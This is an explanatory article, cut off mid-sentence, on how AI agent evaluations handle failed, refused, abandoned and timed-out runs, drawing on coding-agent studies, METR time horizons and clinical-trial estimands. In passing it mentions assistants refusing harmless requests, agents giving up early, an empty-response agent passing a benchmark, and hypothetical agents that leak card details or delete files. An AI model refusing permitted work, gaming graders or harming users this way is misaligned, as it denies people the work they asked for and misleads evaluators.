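Only 47 of the 60 tasks had the five passing runs needed for a map. Those tasks account for 1,815 of the runs. Of these, 1,136 passed, and 122 of the passing runs (10.7%) were Lucky Passes.

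### Last by pass rate, third by quality

The table lists the models by the average quality of their passing runs. The last column shows the average over all runs without the 10-point bonus for passing.

| Model | Pass rate | Quality, passing runs | Quality, passing runs on 22 shared tasks | Quality, all runs | All runs, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 68.0 | 66.1 | 57.4 |
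| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 67.7 | 64.9 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 63.4 | 63.8 | 52.8 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 59.2 | 59.9 | 47.8 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 58.3 | 59.8 | 47.1 | 42.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 58.4 | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 56.1 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 55.5 | 46.6 | 40.6 |

Opus 4.6 passed more than twice as often as GPT-4o but ranks sixth by the quality of its passing runs. One reason is that it sometimes made a quick fix and stopped without testing it. It produced 17 of the 19 Lucky Passes of this kind.

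The quality of passing runs is a conditional score, with coverage of 34.9% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for Opus 4.6. GPT-4o's average could be high because it passes only the easier tasks, if those tasks allow tidier work. An agent that abandons every hard task looks better for the same reason. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's rank may partly reflect which tasks it solves, and they ran three checks.

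### Tasks that every model solved

All eight models solved 22 of the tasks at least once. Restricting the comparison to those tasks does not change the order of the models by quality. GPT-4o's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from 6.7 points to 5.4, so most of the lead does not come from tasks that only some of the models could solve.

But even when models are compared on the same tasks, different shares of their runs are counted. The models made about four or five runs per task on average, and a model that passed once contributes one run while a model that always passed contributes all of them. Suppose two models each attempt a task ten times. Each model starts in the right file and works tidily in five runs, which score 70 for process, and starts in the wrong place in the other five, which score 45. The stronger model recovers from its bad starts and passes all ten runs, which average 57.5. The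 weaker model passes only after good starts, so its passing runs average 70. Its conditional score is 12.5 points higher, even though both models worked equally tidily across all ten runs.

The counterpart of always-answered items here would be runs that both models would pass, not tasks that both have solved. Nobody can identify those runs, because one model's third attempt at a task doesn't correspond to any particular attempt by the other. The mix of tasks among passing runs can also differ between models, unless the evaluator gives each task equal weight. For example, most of one model's passes might come from the easiest few of the 22 tasks, while another's are spread evenly.

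The restriction also removes the hardest tasks, since it excludes any task that even one model never solves. This removed 25 of the 47 tasks. Sahoo and colleagues note that the remaining 22 don't cover the full range of difficulty, and treat the result as a targeted check rather than an alternative ranking.

A larger study, *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks, so difficulty could explain the pattern. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the result reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Comparing runs on the same task removes the bias from task difficulty but can introduce bias from differences between agents, because the agents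 that succeed most often may take more steps on every task. Neither result therefore shows whether extra steps help.

### Difficulty and quality across tasks

Sahoo and colleagues also measured each task's difficulty as the share of runs that failed. Across the 47 tasks, difficulty had zero correlation with the average quality of the passing runs. This is evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion, that passing runs generally score higher on easy tasks.

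The correlation between task difficulty and average quality is weaker evidence than it looks, because different models pass different tasks. Suppose a strong model's passing runs score 70 on an easy task and 65 on a hard one, while a weak model's score 60 on the easy task and it never passes the hard one. If both models pass the easy task equally often, passing runs average 65 on both tasks. The averages then show no effect of difficulty, even though the strong model scored 5 points lower on the hard task. Calculating the correlation separately for each model would avoid this problem.

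The estimate is also imprecise. With 47 tasks, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.3 in either direction. The estimate also doesn't cover tasks that had too few passing runs to be included.

### Quality over every attempt

A failed coding run leaves a full record of what the agent did, unlike a patient who has died and has no quality of life to measure. Evaluators can therefore score the agent's process without choosing a value for a missing score. GPT-4o's failed runs averaged 47.1, so its average over all runs is 0.349 × 63.4 + 0.651 × 47.1 = 52.8, which puts it fourth, just below Opus 4.6 at 53.5. But the 10 points for passing add 7.7 points to Opus's average and only 3.5 to GPT-4o's. Without them, GPT-4o is third again, with 49.3 against Opus's 45.8. The score with the bonus combines tidiness with success, so the score without it is the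 better test of whether GPT-4o works more tidily.

This check is the most informative of the three because it counts failed runs too, which removes selection by passing within the 47 tasks. For example, the two invented models that worked equally tidily would tie instead of differing by 12.5 points. GPT-4o's lead over Opus 4.6 falls from 6.7 points to 3.5 when failed runs count, so selection of passing runs can't explain the whole lead.

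The average over all runs still doesn't measure how the two models would compare on runs that both would pass. A high process score also doesn't mean that an agent is close to a correct fix, since without the bonus, Sonnet 4.5's failed runs averaged 57.7 and its passing runs 57.4. GPT-4o may work in a more orderly way than Opus 4.6 on these tasks, but someone who needs bugs fixed would do better with Opus.

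### Selection before the models were compared

Passing runs shaped the study in two ways before the models were compared. First, a task needed five passing runs to be included. About 63% of the runs in the final set passed, compared with 32% of the excluded runs whose outcome is known. All eight models face the same 47 tasks, so this rule does not give any model an easier list, but it limits the results to tasks that current models can solve fairly often. A task that no model can solve has no map, so even a careful attempt at it gets no score.

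The rule also doesn't account for all the missing runs. The full collection has 1,389 passing runs and the final set has 1,136, so 253 are missing. Thirteen tasks with at most four passing runs each account for at most 52 of these. At least 201 more must have been left out for another reason, which Sahoo and colleagues don't give. If that reason was related to quality or to the model, it could also affect the ranking.

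The maps are also selected, because they contain only routes that led to a pass. Models that pass more often supply more of the runs available for building the maps. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 produced 35% of all passing runs and GPT-4o only 6%, so a high score could partly mean that a model works like the most successful ones. Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the maps without any runs from the model they were scoring. Seven of the eight scores fell, by up to 3.8 points, but GPT-4o still came third and Opus 4.6 sixth. A model's resemblance to its own earlier runs therefore doesn't explain the reversal, though its resemblance to other models' runs still might.

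An unusual but sound approach can also score badly. Sahoo and colleagues put 15 of the 122 Lucky Passes in this category, and leaving them out lowers the overall Lucky Pass rate from 10.7% to 9.4%.

Merging more passing runs would cover more routes, but it can introduce another selection effect. In a pilot with 278 runs on ten other tasks, Sahoo and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the score separated passing runs from failed ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one.

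| Passing runs merged | AUROC | Random draws that could be scored |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.749 | 41 of 41 |
| 5 | 0.777 | 31 of 41 |
| 6 | 0.863 | 13 of 41 |

When six runs were merged, some maps became too large to score, and the remaining draws came from easier cases. Sahoo and colleagues recognised the jump at six as survivorship bias and chose five. But ten draws are already missing at five. If those ten would have averaged less than about 0.66, merging five runs would have done no better than merging two. Comparing the two settings on the same 31 draws would be fairer.

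The tests that decide what counts as a pass can also be unreliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a good fix could fail and be excluded from an average over passing runs.

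OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, and that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen in training. Opus 4.5, for example, recalled details of the fix for a task that also appears in AgentLens. A model that remembers a fix has less need to explore, which could change its process score as well as its chance of passing.

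### Repair time for all patches and for passing patches

Process scores measure how an agent reached its code change, or patch. A developer may care more about how much work the patch still needs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimated that work in its August 2025 *Research Update*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and the researchers reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues. Four of the patches passed the human-written tests, but none was ready to merge.

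The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair a patch, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The two averages imply about 48 minutes for each of the 11 patches that failed:

(15 × 42 − 4 × 26) / 11 = 48

The 42-minute figure is a whole-set score. It measures the expected repair work for each issue handed to the agent, if someone fixes every patch. The 26-minute figure measures the work that remains once a patch is known to have passed, which is useful to a developer who already has good tests. But the tests in this study came from the human solutions to the same issues, and a developer with a new issue would usually have no such tests to sort the patches with.

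Both figures measure repair time, not the time saved by using the agent. METR compares the 26 minutes with the 1.3 hours that human developers took per issue on average, and concludes that repair takes about a third of the original time. But the 1.3 hours covers all 18 issues, while the 26 minutes covers only the four where the agent passed the tests. If those four were shorter than average, repair would take more than a third of their original time. Across all the reviewed patches, repair takes about 54% of the original time.

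Average repair time among passing patches would also be a poor way to compare two agents, because a better agent can look worse on it. Suppose a second agent produced the same patches, except that four of the failing ones now passed and each needed 34 minutes of repair instead of 48. The average among passing patches would rise from 26 to 30 minutes, while the average over all 15 would fall from 42 to about 38.

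METR describes its estimates as very rough. Its own researchers made them by comparing each patch with the human solution, and four passing patches are too few for a precise average. The gap between 26 and 42 minutes is still plausible because all 11 failing patches had faults in their core function, compared with one of the four that passed. Problems with documentation, formatting and missing tests were common in both groups.

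A larger follow-up reports both kinds of score for whether developers would accept a patch. In METR (2026), four maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 AI patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers rejecting about a third of the human patches that the projects had accepted.

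For its main result, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, which gives a merge rate for the whole set. It checked this assumption by showing maintainers 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one issue. Assuming a merge rate of zero for failing patches therefore seems close to the truth here.

METR also reports the merge rate among passing patches, which doesn't depend on the assumption. This is the relevant rate for a maintainer deciding how carefully to review a passing patch. It is less suitable for ranking the models, because it covers 30 patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the additional patches may well be for harder issues. METR warns against comparing these results directly with its 2025 study, where the human solutions averaged over 500 changed lines, versus about 17 in the follow-up.

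## Abandoned and timed-out runs in measures of time and cost

Repair time measures the human work left after an agent has finished. The agent's own runs also take time and money, and evaluators who average these over only the successful runs leave out the time and money spent on failed ones. To include failed runs, evaluators have to decide how to treat each way a run can end.

### How runs end

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the ordinary ways for a run to stop: the agent decides to stop, or it reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A crash can also end a run early.

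| How the run ends | What evaluators may do | Fair treatment when comparing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | Count a success | Count a success |
| Wrong result | Count a failure | Count a failure |
| Agent gives up | Count a failure or drop the run | Count a failure and keep its time and cost |
| Time, step or cost limit | Count a failure or grade the unfinished work | Either, with the same stated limit for every agent |
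| Crash caused by the agent | Count a failure, rerun or drop the run | Count a failure |
| Crash caused by the test system | Count a failure, rerun or drop the run | Rerun |

AI agents often give up on tasks or hit a limit. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), researchers at METR read samples of failed runs and attributed 8 of 31 failures by an early GPT-4 model, and 16 of 32 by o1, to abandoning the task too early. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that 53% of its 32-billion-parameter coding model's failures involved hitting a limit, often before the agent had changed any code. The agent software still submitted any changes made before the cut-off, so a timed-out run could pass.

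Dropping a run is defensible if the cause lay outside the agent and was equally likely whatever the agent did, as with a power cut. Rerunning is better because it keeps the task in the set. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues did this in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a study of what agents spend on one fixed coding task. They compared agents that used ordinary command-line programs with agents that used MCP, a standard way of giving a model a list of tools. The researchers had entered a credential wrongly in one MCP configuration, so the server rejected every call. The run looked like an ordinary partial failure until they read the agent's closing message. After they fixed the credential, three repeat runs all succeeded, and the share of MCP spending that went on failed runs fell from over 40% to 12.9%.

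Rerunning was right here, but evaluators should also check successful runs for setup faults. If they check only failed runs, their corrections can only raise the success rate.

Excluding runs that the agent crashed inflates its success rate. Suppose an agent opens so many browser windows that it crashes the test machine on 20 of 100 tasks, and it solves 60 of the other 80. Its success rate is 75% if the crashed runs are excluded, but a user would get 60 solved tasks out of 100. Limits on how often an agent may call an outside service can cause a similar bias, because an agent that makes more calls is more likely to hit them.

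Evaluators often need to read the record of a run to find out whether the agent or the test environment caused a crash. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used language models to search 1,634 records of runs on three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had encountered at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, though the obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure. A separate category for agents' misuse of tools included repeated errors that crashed the browser, so a browser crash could be a fault in either the test or the agent.

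Reading runs can also uncover faulty grading. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one set of software tasks by 16%. They also found that errors and ambiguities in the airline tasks of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, had lowered leading agents' scores by nearly 50%. Those scores counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts.

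### Empty responses counted as successes

The same airline test had an error in the other direction. Some of its customers ask for things the agent must not do, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent returning only empty responses passed these tasks and scored 38% overall, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

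The score included every task, but it was misleading because the grading counted an empty response as a success. An agent that crashed before its first action on every task could presumably have earned the same 38%. One remedy is to require the agent to tell the customer when a request is impossible. Another is to report scores for possible and impossible requests separately, which would expose an agent that never does anything.

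Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of checks on tasks, grading and reporting. They advise evaluators to manage call limits on outside services, detect interruptions, and stop the evaluation when one occurs. Otherwise, the final average could mix the agent's failures with the service's without anyone noticing.

Benchmarks can also give a blank answer too little credit. Kapoor and colleagues point out that tests of web agents give the same score of zero to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while attempting the task.

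### Cost per successful run and cost per success

Suppose agent A attempts 100 tasks. It succeeds on 50, at $2 each, and fails on 50, at $8 each. Its successful runs cost $2 on average, but its operator has spent $500 to get 50 successes, or $10 per success. In general,

cost per success obtained = average cost of a successful run + (failures / successes) × average cost of a failed run

which here is 2 + (50/50) × 8 = 10. Agent B also succeeds on half the tasks, at $3 each, but its failures cost only $1.

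| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per successful run | $2 | $3 |
| Cost per task attempted | $5 | $2 |
| Cost per success obtained | $10 | $4 |

A reader who saw only the first row would choose the agent that costs two and a half times as much for the same number of successes.

Cost per successful run, like average repair time among passing patches, can rise when an agent improves, because the tasks it newly solves may cost more than the ones it already solved.

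In *SWE-Effi* (2025), Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues measured the resources that failed runs use. They ran five kinds of agent software with each of three models on the same 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows four of the 15 combinations. Its last column applies the formula above to tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

| Agent software and model | Issues solved | Tokens per solved issue's run | Tokens per unsolved issue's run | Tokens per success obtained |
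|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover, GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 25,000 | 328,000 | 2.4 million |
| Agentless, Qwen3-32B | 48% | 54,000 | 79,000 | 140,000 |
| AutoCodeRover, Qwen3-32B | 38% | 51,000 | 91,000 | 200,000 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 1.9 million | 8.9 million | 82 million |

AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o-mini used the fewest tokens per successful run of all 15 combinations, but it ranks twelfth when total tokens across all runs are divided by the number of successes. At the prices Fan and colleagues used, each of its successes cost about 42 cents, compared with 3 cents for Agentless with Qwen3-32B. The SWE-agent figure is based on only five successes, but the gap between 1.9 million and 82 million tokens is too large for the small sample to matter much.

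The evaluator's limit partly determines how much a failed run costs. Fan and colleagues capped SWE-agent's spending at $1 per issue, and GPT-4o-mini's low prices let it make many more calls before reaching the cap. A lower cap would have made its failures cheaper, but might also have prevented some of its successes.

### Are failed runs always more expensive?

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) studied coding agents repairing bugs that need changes in several places and found that failed attempts cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones. But in Fan and colleagues' tests, Agentless with GPT-4o-mini used nearly the same number of tokens in failed and successful runs, and its successful runs took longer. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps, so it has little chance to keep trying after it gets stuck.

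Alier Forment and colleagues report that the median failed run used about twice as many tokens as the median completed one. At least part of this gap arises because the two kinds of agent software that used the fewest tokens supplied 8 of the 40 completed runs and none of the failures. Among the other five kinds, failures made up 16% of runs but only 7% of tokens with the command line and 10% with MCP, so the average failed run used fewer tokens than the average success. A few successes with very high token use raise the average for successes, but the data don't support a general rule that failed runs use more tokens.

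Task difficulty also complicates the comparison, because a harder starting point may cause both the failure and the extra effort (*EvoCode-Bench*, 2026). *SWE-Marathon* (2026) addresses this by ranking runs of the same task by token use. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed modestly more often than the fifth that used the most (11.3% versus 8.3%).

Differences in task difficulty can also distort comparisons between successful runs. In *SWE-smith*, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 24.9 steps and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 29.1, each on the tasks it solved. On the tasks both models solved, they averaged 24.8 and 25.6 steps. Most of the smaller model's apparent efficiency came from solving easier tasks.

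### Retries and early stopping

Agent A's $10 is the cost per success over a batch of tasks like the one tested. It is not necessarily the cost of retrying one task until the agent solves it, because some tasks may be beyond the agent. *FC-SWE* (2026) reports that, before special training, a model solved 27.9% of 500 coding tasks on the first attempt and 53.0% within six. With a 27.9% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved 86% within six.

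An agent can also achieve a low cost per success by attempting very little. If it solves one easy task for 10 cents and immediately abandons the rest, its cost per success is close to 10 cents, so evaluators also need to report the success rate.

The same trade-off arises when developers add a rule that stops runs likely to fail. *StopLoss* (2026), which trains agents to do this, acknowledges that stopping early can lower the success rate unnoticed, and reports wrongly stopped runs alongside the savings. Suppose the rule stops agent A's 50 failing runs at $2 each instead of $8, but also stops five runs that would have succeeded, at $1 each. Total spending falls from $500 to $195, and cost per success from $10 to $4.33. The rule saves $305 and loses five successes, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than $61.

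### Time limits and the Kaplan–Meier estimate

An evaluator who cuts off a run after an hour knows only that completing the task would have taken longer than that. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Averaging only the completed runs discards this information and makes the agent look faster than it is. Entering the cut-off as the completion time also understates the true time.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate counts each censored run until it stopped. At each success, the analyst multiplies the estimated share of runs still unfinished by the fraction of runs still in progress that did not succeed at that moment. In an invented example with five runs, maintenance on the test machine interrupts one at 20 minutes, and another reaches the 60-minute limit.

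| Minutes | Event | Runs in progress just before | Estimated share unfinished afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Success | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 20 | Interrupted | 4 | 80% |
| 30 | Success | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 50 | Success | 2 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |
| 60 | Time limit | 1 | 27% |

The estimated chance of success within an hour is 73%. Dropping the two unfinished runs would give 100%, and counting both as failures would give 60%.

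The calculation assumes that the interrupted run would have continued like the runs still in progress at 20 minutes. This is reasonable if scheduled maintenance stopped the run, but doubtful if a spending cap did, because an agent that reaches the cap after 20 minutes may be stuck in an expensive loop. For a spending cap, evaluators can do the same calculation in dollars instead of minutes, so that every run has the same cut-off.

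Recorded times may also not reflect ordinary use. Kapoor and colleagues ran many evaluations in parallel and warn that delays from call limits could make their timings unrepresentative. Fan and colleagues replaced the measured waiting time for each model call with a prediction based on the number of tokens.

### Giving up as a competing event

Now suppose the run that ended at 20 minutes stopped because the agent gave up, and nothing outside the agent cut it short. The run was never going to finish, so giving up is a competing event, meaning one that rules out the event of interest. Wrong answers and crashes caused by the agent are also competing events.

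The correct calculation keeps the abandoned run in the denominator. After 60 minutes, three of the five runs have succeeded, one has given up and one is unfinished, so the chance of success within an hour is 60%. The Kaplan–Meier figure of 73% would apply to a hypothetical agent that never gives up, and only if the abandoned run would have gone as well as the others.

The error can be much larger. An agent might give up on four of five tasks after 5 minutes and solve the fifth after 10. If the analyst treats the four abandoned runs as censored, only one run remains at 10 minutes, and it succeeds. The Kaplan–Meier estimate then gives the agent a 100% chance of success within 10 minutes, although it solved only one of the five tasks.

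### The restricted mean

An average completion time doesn't exist if some runs never succeed. Evaluators can instead choose a limit and count every run without a success as having taken that long. The result is the restricted mean time to success, a whole-set score with the limit as its stated value for gaps. In the five-run example with one abandoned run, it is

(10 + 60 + 30 + 50 + 60) / 5 = 42 minutes

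The three successful runs took an average of 30 minutes. The machine was busy for an average of 34 minutes per run, counting the abandoned run as 20 minutes because the agent freed the machine when it gave up. The 34-minute average is useful for planning computer capacity, but scoring agents by it would reward giving up sooner.

If an outside interruption censors a run, the restricted mean is the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve up to the limit. In the version with maintenance at 20 minutes, the area is 39.3 minutes.

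Fan and colleagues' effectiveness scores are a form of this measure. They plot the share of issues solved against the resources used per issue, up to a cap, and take the area under the curve as a fraction of the maximum. This equals

1 − restricted mean / cap

For local computing time, which covers work such as running tests, the cap is 30 minutes. Agentless with Qwen3-32B solved 48% of issues and scored 30.3%, which corresponds to a restricted mean of 20.9 minutes. AutoCodeRover with the same model solved only 38% but scored 37.9%, a restricted mean of 18.6 minutes, because its successful runs needed less than 6 seconds of computing time, compared with about 11 minutes for Agentless.

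The ranking depends on the cap. If a longer cap produced no further successes, Agentless would have the lower restricted mean for any cap above about 54 minutes, because each unsolved issue would add more time to the mean. Evaluators should base the cap on how long a user would wait, and preferably set it before seeing the results.

### Success weighted by path length

Robot navigation researchers had a similar problem before language-model agents existed. A robot that reaches its goal only when the goal is nearby can have very efficient successful routes. Their measure, success weighted by path length, gives each attempt a score of

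S × L / max(P, L)

and averages over all attempts. S is 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, L is the length of the shortest possible route, and P is the length of the route the robot took.

Suppose a robot makes three attempts. It takes the shortest route on one, takes a route twice as long on another, and fails the third, so it scores (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. A second robot takes the shortest route once and fails twice, so it scores 0.33. Averaging over only the successful attempts would have favoured the second robot, by 1.0 to 0.75.

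The measure prevents a robot from improving its score by failing on hard routes, but it gives every failure a zero, whether the robot wanders for an hour first or stops at once. The measure is also hard to apply to programming, where nobody knows the shortest route to a fix.

### Human attempts in METR's time horizons

Selecting successful attempts also affects the human times that researchers use to judge AI. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes with 50% probability. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting

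chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 50%.

For most tasks, t is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 on tasks lasting seconds. The seven longest research tasks in the original study had a fixed length of eight hours, and researchers estimated the length of another 21 tasks without timing anyone.

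Leaving out failures tends to make tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 8 hours, and a third runs out of time after 8. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 4 hours. Even if the third person had been about to finish, the geometric mean of all three times would be about 5 hours. A failure after 10 minutes would reveal much less about the task's length, because nearly everyone needs longer than that.

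If tasks take humans longer than METR assumes, the time horizons are also longer, because they are measured by how long an agent's tasks take humans. One of the original study's main authors acknowledges this in a January note (METR, 2026). The researchers left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The author expects that survival analysis, the family of methods that includes Kaplan–Meier, would increase the measured task lengths.

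Treating abandoned human attempts as censored would not necessarily give the right task lengths. That treatment is plausible for someone who stops because of a scheduling conflict, but someone who gives up because the task is too hard might never have finished. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* says that METR has played down human success rates because participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. It argues that comparing AI with these imperfect human results is still a better guide to human-level ability than requiring the same success rate at every task length.

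*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. The time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is partly because a uniform error doesn't affect the growth rate. For example, if every task were 40% longer, every horizon would be 40% longer too. The trend would change if the percentage error were larger for long tasks. This could happen if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

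Other choices bias the times in the opposite direction. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's standing explanation of its method, says that METR's human times probably overestimate what an expert would need, because the participants knew less about each task's background than someone who does the work daily. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, a much larger difference than the one from leaving out failures.

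In its standing explanation, METR still uses the geometric mean of successful times, and substitutes expert estimates or times from quality checks where it has no reliable human time. METR's latest version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. If nobody has completed a task, there are no successful times to select, so the accuracy of its length depends entirely on the estimate. METR had already warned in a January note that most of its longer tasks lacked human times, so a consistent error in estimating them could distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025.

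## Which comparison answers which question

The evaluations in the earlier sections handled refused and unfinished items in many ways. Drug trials also vary in how they handle patients who stop treatment, switch drugs or die before investigators can measure the outcome. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings drug regulators and companies together to set technical standards, sorted the options into five strategies in its guideline E9(R1), *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). The guideline also suits AI evaluations.

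### Stating the estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study aims to estimate. ICH wants investigators to define it before they design the trial by specifying the treatments, the patients, the outcome, a summary such as the mean, and how they will handle "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment begins that change what a measurement means or make it impossible, such as a switch to another drug or a death.

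In an AI evaluation, the treatments are the versions of the system, the patients are the items, and the intercurrent events include refusals and abandoned runs. "The difference in average harm over these 1,000 requests, counting a refusal as zero" is an estimand, but "the difference in harm per answer" is not, because it doesn't fix the set of requests. Stating the estimand keeps different notions of performance separate. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may conflate them.

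ICH separates intercurrent events from missing data, such as a measurement lost because the trial ended before a patient's last visit. In an AI evaluation, a refusal counts as an intercurrent event, while a result lost to a power cut on the test machine counts as missing data. One study can use different strategies for different events, such as counting refusals as failures and rerunning tasks after a power cut.

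### The five strategies

| Strategy | Treatment of a refused or unfinished item | Measure from an earlier case | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the item's final score, whether or not the event happened | DISCERN score for Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 5 taking over refused tasks | A customer choosing a service |
| Hypothetical | Use the score the item would have had without the event | Weapons-related tests of a helpful-only model | A forecaster of dangerous capabilities |
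| Composite | Make the event part of the outcome and give it a value | Harm per request, with a refusal as zero | A safety team deciding on a release |
| While on treatment | Use only what happened before the event | Machine time per run, up to the point where the agent gives up | An operator planning computing capacity |
| Principal stratum | Keep only items on which neither version would have the event | Fable against Opus on the DISCERN tasks both answered | A developer asking whether the answers themselves changed |

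The treatment policy strategy works only when there is an outcome to score after the event. ICH notes that it generally doesn't work for deaths, and it also doesn't work for a refusal that ends the conversation. It works for Fable because another model can finish the task, much as a patient in a trial may receive a rescue drug. It also works for failed coding runs, as in AgentLens's average over all runs.

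ICH asks investigators who use the hypothetical strategy to specify the scenario exactly. It sees limited value in asking how patients who stopped because of side effects would have done if they had continued. The equivalent question for AI, how a model would have scored if it hadn't refused, is more useful because someone who steals or jailbreaks a model can remove its refusals. But evaluators still have to specify the scenario, because switching off outside classifiers, training a model without refusals and intervening on its internal activity could each produce a different score.

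The while-on-treatment strategy can favor agents that stop early, as machine time does. ICH notes that a treatment may itself shorten the period over which investigators measure its effects. A safety team can still use this strategy to measure the harm an agent does before refusing, as with AgentHarm's refused runs.

Comparing two conditional scores doesn't fit any of the five strategies. It resembles comparing patients who stayed on the new drug with patients who stayed on the old one, and ICH warns that such a comparison mixes the treatments' effects with differences between the patients. The principal stratum strategy avoids this by comparing the drugs only in patients who would stay on whichever one they were given. ICH says investigators should report the share of patients in the stratum where possible. At DISCERN's third level, for example, the stratum for Fable and Opus could contain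 at most two of 22 tasks.

A conditional score is still the right one for predicting how far to trust an answer, but the five strategies are for comparing treatments.

### What a composite hides

A composite score depends on the value given to each event, and that value can decide which system wins. Suppose two assistants each receive 100 harmless requests. The bolder one answers 95 of them with an average quality of 0.60, and the more cautious one answers 75 with an average of 0.72. If a refusal is worth *v*, their total scores are

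bolder: 57 + 5*v*

more cautious: 54 + 25*v*

If a refusal scores 0, the bolder assistant leads by 57 to 54. If a refusal scores *v* = 0.3, perhaps because it is prompt and tells the user where else to look, the cautious assistant leads by 61.5 to 58.5. They tie at *v* = 0.15. Similarly, whether Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher on AA-Omniscience depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

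An evaluator can report the tie value alongside the scores. Readers then only have to decide whether a refusal is worth more or less than 0.15 to them, which is easier than choosing an exact value.

ICH says that the values investigators assign to failures should reflect the patient's lack of benefit, and that death may need a different value from stopping treatment because of a side effect. AI evaluators could make similar distinctions, since giving every failure a zero treats them all as equally bad. An agent that declines a task immediately wastes little of its user's time. One that works for an hour and then gives up wastes more, and one that deletes the user's files before crashing may leave the user worse off than before.

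### Ranking outcomes instead of pricing them

Evaluators who can't agree on what value to give each outcome may still agree on how to rank the outcomes. Generalised pairwise comparison, a method from medical statistics, uses only the ranking. In heart trials, for instance, analysts pair a treated patient with an untreated one and compare them on one outcome at a time until they find a difference, which decides the pair. They first check who died earlier. If neither died, they check who had a stroke earlier, and if neither had a stroke, who had fewer hospital stays.

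The win probability is the share of pairs that the treated patient wins, plus half the share of ties. *Statistical inference with win statistics in cluster-randomized trials with hierarchical composite outcomes* (2026) defines several related measures. The win difference is the share of wins minus the share of losses. The win ratio divides wins by losses and ignores ties. The win odds also divide wins by losses, but count each tie as half a win and half a loss.

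OpenAI's SimpleQA results show how this works for models. The shares of right, wrong and declined questions were 22%, 26% and 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and 24%, 75% and 1% for o4-mini. Suppose an evaluator ranks a right answer above declining and declining above a wrong answer, then compares a random response from each model. gpt-5-thinking-mini wins if it is right and o4-mini isn't, or if it declines and o4-mini is wrong:

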